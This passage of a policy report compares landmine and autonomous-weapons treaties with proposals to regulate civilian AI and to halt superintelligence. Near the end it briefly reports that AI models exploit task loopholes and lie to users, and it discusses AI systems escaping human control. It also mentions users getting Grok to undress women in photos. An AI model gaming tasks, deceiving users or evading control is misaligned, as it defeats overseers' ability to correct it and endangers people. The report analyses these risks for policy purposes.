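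Some governments also expect autonomy to save lives. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, summarizes the case made by states developing the weapons. Machines can replace soldiers in dangerous positions, process data faster than people, and arguably attack more accurately than systems under human control. Greater accuracy could spare civilians too. This argument is serious and may become stronger as AI improves, but it is mostly an objection to the proposed ban on targeting people. The two-tier approach would still permit an accurate system that attacks tanks or missiles, provided that people kept control of it. An army might also use better accuracy to carry out more attacks, so fewer errors per strike would not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths.

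The hardest argument to answer is that rivals will not give up autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam the radio link that a remotely piloted drone depends on. An autonomous drone can continue without the link, so an army that gave up autonomy would lose an advantage that its opponent kept. Blanchard adds that cheap autonomous weapons are expendable and can help armies short of frontline troops. Campaigners against landmines could cite studies that found mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no comparable evidence, and the war in Ukraine makes it hard to believe that autonomy is militarily useless.

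The major powers' behavior supports this pessimism. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations then warned that talks on binding rules could become disconnected from what armies were doing. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

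Advocates reply that a treaty need not include every state. Article 36, the advocacy group that introduced the idea of meaningful human control, argues in *Next Steps towards Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems* that legal standards would reduce risks and protect civilians even if some states stayed out. The main evidence for this claim is the landmine treaty.

### The landmine treaty under pressure

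The treaty's clearest achievement is the removal of physical weapons. Since it entered into force, 94 parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines, and 32 have finished clearing their land, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. MAG, a demining charity, reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that 163 square kilometers were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025. Destroyed mines cannot injure anyone, and a government that changes its mind has to buy or build new ones.

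Political scientists have also credited the treaty with restraining governments that never joined, but this effect is harder to establish. The United States, for example, stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The treaty cannot have caused that decision, although the wider campaign may have helped sustain it. US restraint seems to have lasted while it required little sacrifice and weakened by 2024, when Washington agreed to supply such mines to Ukraine, an ally that needed them.

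Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have come under the same pressure. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia or lie close to it, withdrew in 2025 and 2026. Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. A state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends. Suspension offered a way around that rule, but the treaty does not allow suspension, and Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls the attempt unlawful. In November 2026, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported that Europe was again planning for anti-personnel mines.

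Casualties are also rising. The newest *Landmine Monitor* recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). That is about 10% more than the 6,279 casualties recorded in the previous year's edition, according to UN News (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the toll.

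The details complicate that explanation. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, together about half of the world total, and neither country belongs to the treaty. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents are laying mines. Syria's count rose by more than 50% because, after the Assad government fell, people returned to land contaminated during earlier fighting. That rise appears to account for most of the global increase. The five European withdrawals cannot explain the increase, since *Landmine Monitor* still listed all five countries as in the process of leaving when it published its 2025 findings.

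Casualty totals are therefore a poor measure of whether the treaty works. They count people hurt by old mines and other explosives along with those hurt by new mines, and they depend on whether researchers can reach the victims. They rise when wars spread and sometimes when wars end. Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the treaty. Destroyed stockpiles are better evidence, but the governments that saw little use for mines were probably the most willing to join, and some would have scrapped aging stocks anyway.

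The withdrawals are more informative because they show what members did when circumstances changed. Five governments that had accepted an absolute ban abandoned it once they feared an invasion by a neighbor that had never joined. This is strong evidence that the norm can give way under a direct military threat, at least among states that border a hostile power. It is weaker evidence of a general collapse, since the treaty still binds 162 countries and Lebanon, where there has been recent fighting, joined during the latest reporting period. But the stigma did not stop Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea or Ukraine from using mines.

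A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face this test sooner. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty had more than two decades to build habits of compliance before some began to leave, while a new treaty would open for signature during a period of rearmament. Governments near Russia would have to decide whether to give up anti-personnel systems that Russia could keep using. Some might refuse to join, or join and later leave. The treaty could still constrain its members, influence what their companies export and give critics a standard to cite. It would be much less likely to stop an arms race among the countries that refused to sign.

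### The movement's reply and the options short of a treaty

For its May 2026 guide, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic interviewed 14 campaigners from three global campaigns, six NGOs and a think tank. All still valued humanitarian disarmament, but they described having less money and less access to decision-makers. The guide cites a fall of more than 30% in global humanitarian funding between 2024 and 2025. Some organizations can no longer afford to do research or bring survivors to conferences.

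The guide's main change in strategy is to shift attention from diplomats in Geneva and New York to officials and voters in national capitals, where governments decide their positions before talks begin. It recommends working through regional meetings and giving more support to national groups, which understand local fears better than foreign campaigners do. It also suggests seeking limited agreement with political leaders who usually oppose disarmament. This seems a sensible response to the withdrawals, since the five governments withdrew over national security concerns that humanitarian arguments alone were unlikely to overcome.

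The guide is less convincing as evidence that the approach remains viable. Its interviews include only campaigners, who have obvious reasons to believe in their work, and no officials from the governments that left the treaties. The guide also advises campaigners to present setbacks as the work of particular states or the result of consensus rules, rather than as a sign that the norms have failed. That may be good messaging, and it is partly true of the CCW, but it does not explain the landmine withdrawals, in which no procedural rule got in the way and governments decided that they wanted the weapon.

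SIPRI researchers have looked for ground between a treaty and no treaty. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* finds that hybrid approaches are gaining traction. In his own article, Blanchard draws on that research to argue that a "ban or bust" debate hides the range of choices that policymakers are considering:

- Rules could cover only humanitarian harm, or extend to human rights and international security.
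- Governments could adopt a binding treaty, make political commitments, or continue a structured dialogue.
- They could seek a complete set of rules at once, or begin with guidance on how existing law applies and add to it later.

Supporters of gradual steps think that even nonbinding guidance can influence armies and prepare the way for law. Others fear that a modest agreement would use up the political will for a stronger one. The history of landmines partly supports both views. A weak protocol in 1996 did not prevent a ban the following year, but the ban happened because dissatisfied governments moved the negotiations to a different forum.

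Softer commitments may not bring in the major powers either. The declaration they refused to sign in Spain was not a treaty, which suggests that they object to the content of the limits as well as to their legal force. Some common text may be possible, since the United States was willing to discuss optional guidelines. If those guidelines only restated existing law, the military powers would take part but would not have to change much. A treaty among willing states would impose real obligations, but mostly on countries that do not lead in the technology.

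## Extending the approach to AI harms outside weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons already apply the term "digital dehumanization" to civilian technology as well. It means reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) places weapons at the severe end of a scale that also includes exam grades, bank loans, welfare payments and arrests based on facial recognition. The parallel is partly technical, because a weapon compares heat signatures or movement patterns with a target profile much as a police system compares the distance between someone's eyes with a database. The paper's civilian examples include a Swedish system that stopped payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people and a British grading algorithm that officials scrapped in 2020 after a public outcry.

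Others in the movement, rather than Docherty, have extended the approach beyond weapons. *Digital Dehumanisation*, Jones's 2021 essay for the campaign, begins with smart homes and predictive policing, and Human Rights Watch (2023) mentions self-driving cars and medical diagnoses.

### How far the proposals go

The campaign's legal demands have stayed much narrower than its language. Jones ends by calling for a treaty on weapons, and the campaign's page on *Digital Dehumanisation* asks for new law on "autonomy in weapons systems". The campaign uses civilian harms mainly as evidence for that treaty. *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022), by the campaign's research team, Automated Decision Research, reviewed the AI policies of 40 states. The team argued that because many of these governments already worried about bias, opacity and accountability in civilian systems, they should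 take the same problems seriously in weapons. The report also cites a 2021 call by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights until safeguards exist. Her proposal looks more like disarmament for civilian AI, but it came from the UN's human rights system, which has its own law and institutions for such harms.

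Religious figures have also drawn on disarmament to discuss AI harms outside weapons. In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and cited algorithms that deny people healthcare and jobs because of prejudiced data (OSV News, 2026). Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian worker writing on an ICRC blog, compares a weapon that targets a person with a biometric database that reduces a refugee to a record. But Owuamanam calls for binding rules only for weapons. For civilian AI, he asks developers to learn from a wider range of moral traditions, such as the African idea that relationships make a person who they are.

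The most concrete step beyond autonomous weapons still concerns military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) joins Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. This would cover software that recommends targets to a person, which the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons leaves out. One reason for the moratorium is the speed of AI targeting. During a 2025 exercise in Estonia, British forces tested a prototype that its backers said could cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses such a method cannot then use lack of time to excuse failing to check its targets. The organization also warns against treating AI as a single "weapon", since AI includes many general-purpose technologies that work together. Its proposed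 moratorium therefore applies to a use of AI, which avoids having to define the technology.

*Regulating new tools of warfare*, a 2022 report by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, reached a similar conclusion about AI, cyber operations and space. Docherty advised on the report and reviewed parts of it. It recommends banning particular applications, targets and effects, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or space weapons that leave contamination behind. Its model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars the use of any toxic chemical for non-peaceful purposes and so also covers chemicals not yet invented. The report also recommends rules for civilian technology, but mainly because people could turn it into weapons.

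Project Ploughshares argues that treaties that succeeded without the major powers built on already well-established humanitarian norms. Norms for emerging technologies are only beginning to form, so the organization considers it essential to include the states with the core technical capabilities. If that is right, a coalition of willing governments has less to build on in AI than the coalition behind the 1997 landmine treaty had.

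### Why superintelligence treaties use other precedents

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) have drawn mainly on nuclear and chemical arms control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute provide a full draft treaty. The institute believes that AI built with current methods could escape human control and kill everyone. The treaty would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

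The draft regulates computation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. It would work as follows:

- Developers could not train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 required.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
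- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.
- Governments would restrict research into better training methods.

The last rule exists because better methods would gradually make the first ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after two years a developer could stay within the limit and match a model that once needed nine times as much computation.

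Verification partly explains the draft treaty's choice of precedents. The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips, so the treaty needs inspections that work between rivals. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. The draft treaty copies that convention's short-notice inspections. The Mine Ban Treaty relies on governments' own reports and on requests for clarification, which give much less assurance to a government that expects its rival to cheat.

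The other reason is that every leading developer has to take part. The draft takes its preamble and basic structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway, and Scher and colleagues argue that the world could not survive a comparable failure with superintelligence. Their treaty would therefore deny AI chips to countries that did not join, impose sanctions if necessary and, as a last resort, allow members to disrupt a dangerous project. Humanitarian treaties, by contrast, put pressure on non-members through stigma and persuasion.

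Scher and colleagues cite one precedent that campaigners against autonomous weapons also like, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, to show that states can prohibit a weapon in advance. But the protocol is not designed to stop anyone from testing such a laser or building one by accident, and Scher and colleagues want a treaty that prevents even someone creating superintelligence by accident.

The politics also differ from those of the landmine campaign, whose supporters left the CCW to escape vetoes by major powers. This agreement would give a veto to each member of its executive council, which at first would be only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues include the veto because they think the agreement would fail without either country.

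The draft acknowledges that precedents show only that a mechanism is feasible, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept the treaty. The United States has also left two of the treaties the draft cites as precedents, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Even strong verification that can detect cheating cannot keep a government in a treaty it no longer wants.

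### Two cases compared

The following comparison is this report's own analysis. It applies four questions to two AI harms, with landmines as the benchmark.

| | Anti-personnel mines | Apps that make sexual images without consent | Loss of control over a highly capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there documented harm? | Thousands of casualties a year | Yes, with victims who can testify | Warning signs, but no catastrophe |
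| Can a ban define its object? | Yes, by how the mine works | Yes for dedicated apps, less easily for general image tools | Only through a substitute such as computing power |
| Are there victims to assist? | Survivors, families and communities | The people in the images | Perhaps after a small incident, but none after the worst |
| Does a partial ban help? | Yes | Yes, though websites cross borders | Mostly by buying time |

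"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used one on pictures of more than 20 local girls. Like the early landmine campaign, a campaign against these apps can point to a concrete injury that the public understands at once and to victims who can describe it. The apps also lack the military value that made landmines hard to ban, so the major powers have no security reason to oppose a ban.

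National laws already address such images. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish them without consent, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A British law of 2025 made it a crime to create or request such an image of an adult. These laws target the images and the people who make or share them, but largely not the apps used to make them. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban the apps too, and in 2026 the European Union moved to add them to the practices its AI Act prohibits.

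Undressing apps are easy to define when a company advertises them for that purpose, but harder when a general image tool can do the same thing. In early 2026, users got Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. A ban on dedicated apps would not have covered Grok, while a ban on every tool capable of this would cover much ordinary image software. Lawmakers could instead prohibit offering a tool without reasonable safeguards against this use. This resembles the regulated tier of the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons and Project Ploughshares' advice to regulate uses.

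Remedial obligations would suit this case well. Victims need help removing images, finding out who made them, and dealing with the effects on their health and schooling. The cluster munition treaty's broad definition of a victim, which includes psychological injury and social marginalization, would fit them almost unchanged. But a treaty might add fairly little to national laws. It would probably be most useful for making police cooperate across borders, pressuring countries that host the apps, and requiring support for victims where governments now offer none.

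Loss of control would occur if developers could no longer stop an AI system that was pursuing goals they did not intend. Scher and colleagues point to models that exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at top AI conferences put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. The models' behavior is evidence that developers do not fully control them, but it falls far short of catastrophe, and the survey measures only opinion. The campaign for the nuclear ban also aimed to prevent a future disaster, but it could bring survivors of Hiroshima and of nuclear tests to the negotiations. Waiting for comparable testimony about loss of control could mean acting too late.

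Superintelligence is also hard to define. The draft treaty defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability nobody can safely test. Computation can be measured, but a limit on it could stop harmless projects and miss a dangerous one that used a more efficient method. The draft would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Its technical body would need to revise the limits as methods improved, whereas negotiators could settle the definition of an anti-personnel mine once.

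Governments could agree in advance to help the victims of smaller incidents, for example if an AI system escaped control and damaged hospital networks before anyone stopped it. But nobody would be left to help after the extinction that Scher and colleagues fear, so the treaty could succeed only by preventing it.

### When one outsider can endanger everyone

The fourth question probably matters most. A state that destroys its mines and clears its fields prevents injuries on its own territory, even if its neighbors do nothing. These benefits add up, so a treaty with many members can save many lives even without the great powers. The same is broadly true of nudify apps. A country that removes them from app stores and cuts off their payments protects at least some of its residents, even if determined users can find a foreign website.

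The danger from loss of control extends beyond the country that takes the risk. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 65%. If nine stop, the chance falls to 10%, but people in the nine countries or companies that stopped still face all of the remaining risk. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of a partial ban, because the developers most willing to stop are probably the most careful, so the one that continues may be more dangerous than average. That developer may also have time to reach capabilities that one of the others would otherwise have reached first.

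Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years before another developer caught up. The delay would be useful if researchers used it to make AI safer or diplomats used it to recruit more countries, but the protection would be temporary, whereas a cleared minefield stays safe unless someone mines it again.

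A defender of the humanitarian approach could reply that there are ways to influence the leaders without universal membership. Frontier AI development is concentrated in two countries, so a national ban in either would reach many of the leading companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI. If enough of them came to see work on superintelligence as shameful, companies would struggle to recruit. Campaigners could also target investors. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic describes how the campaign against nuclear weapons worked with an Italian bank and published reports on companies and universities connected to the weapons, which inspired local protests. Campaigners could try the same with AI laboratories.

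This reply is partly convincing, particularly against the idea that only a treaty among great powers can achieve anything. Stigma could also help create the political will that Scher and colleagues say is missing, and their own plan begins with modest steps to build trust and transparency. But the evidence from weapons is mixed. As an example of stigma affecting countries outside a treaty, Project Ploughshares noted in 2022 that the United States had used cluster munitions only once since 2003, in Yemen in 2009. In 2023, the United States began sending them to Ukraine.

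The prohibited AI would also be harder to stigmatize than landmines. Landmines caused visible injuries and had limited military use, while the prohibited AI would differ from permitted AI mainly in the amount of computation behind it, and many people would expect it to cure diseases or make them rich. Secret projects would escape public shame. A government that banned such work at home would have to keep the ban in place while a rival continued, and five European states left the Mine Ban Treaty under similar pressure.
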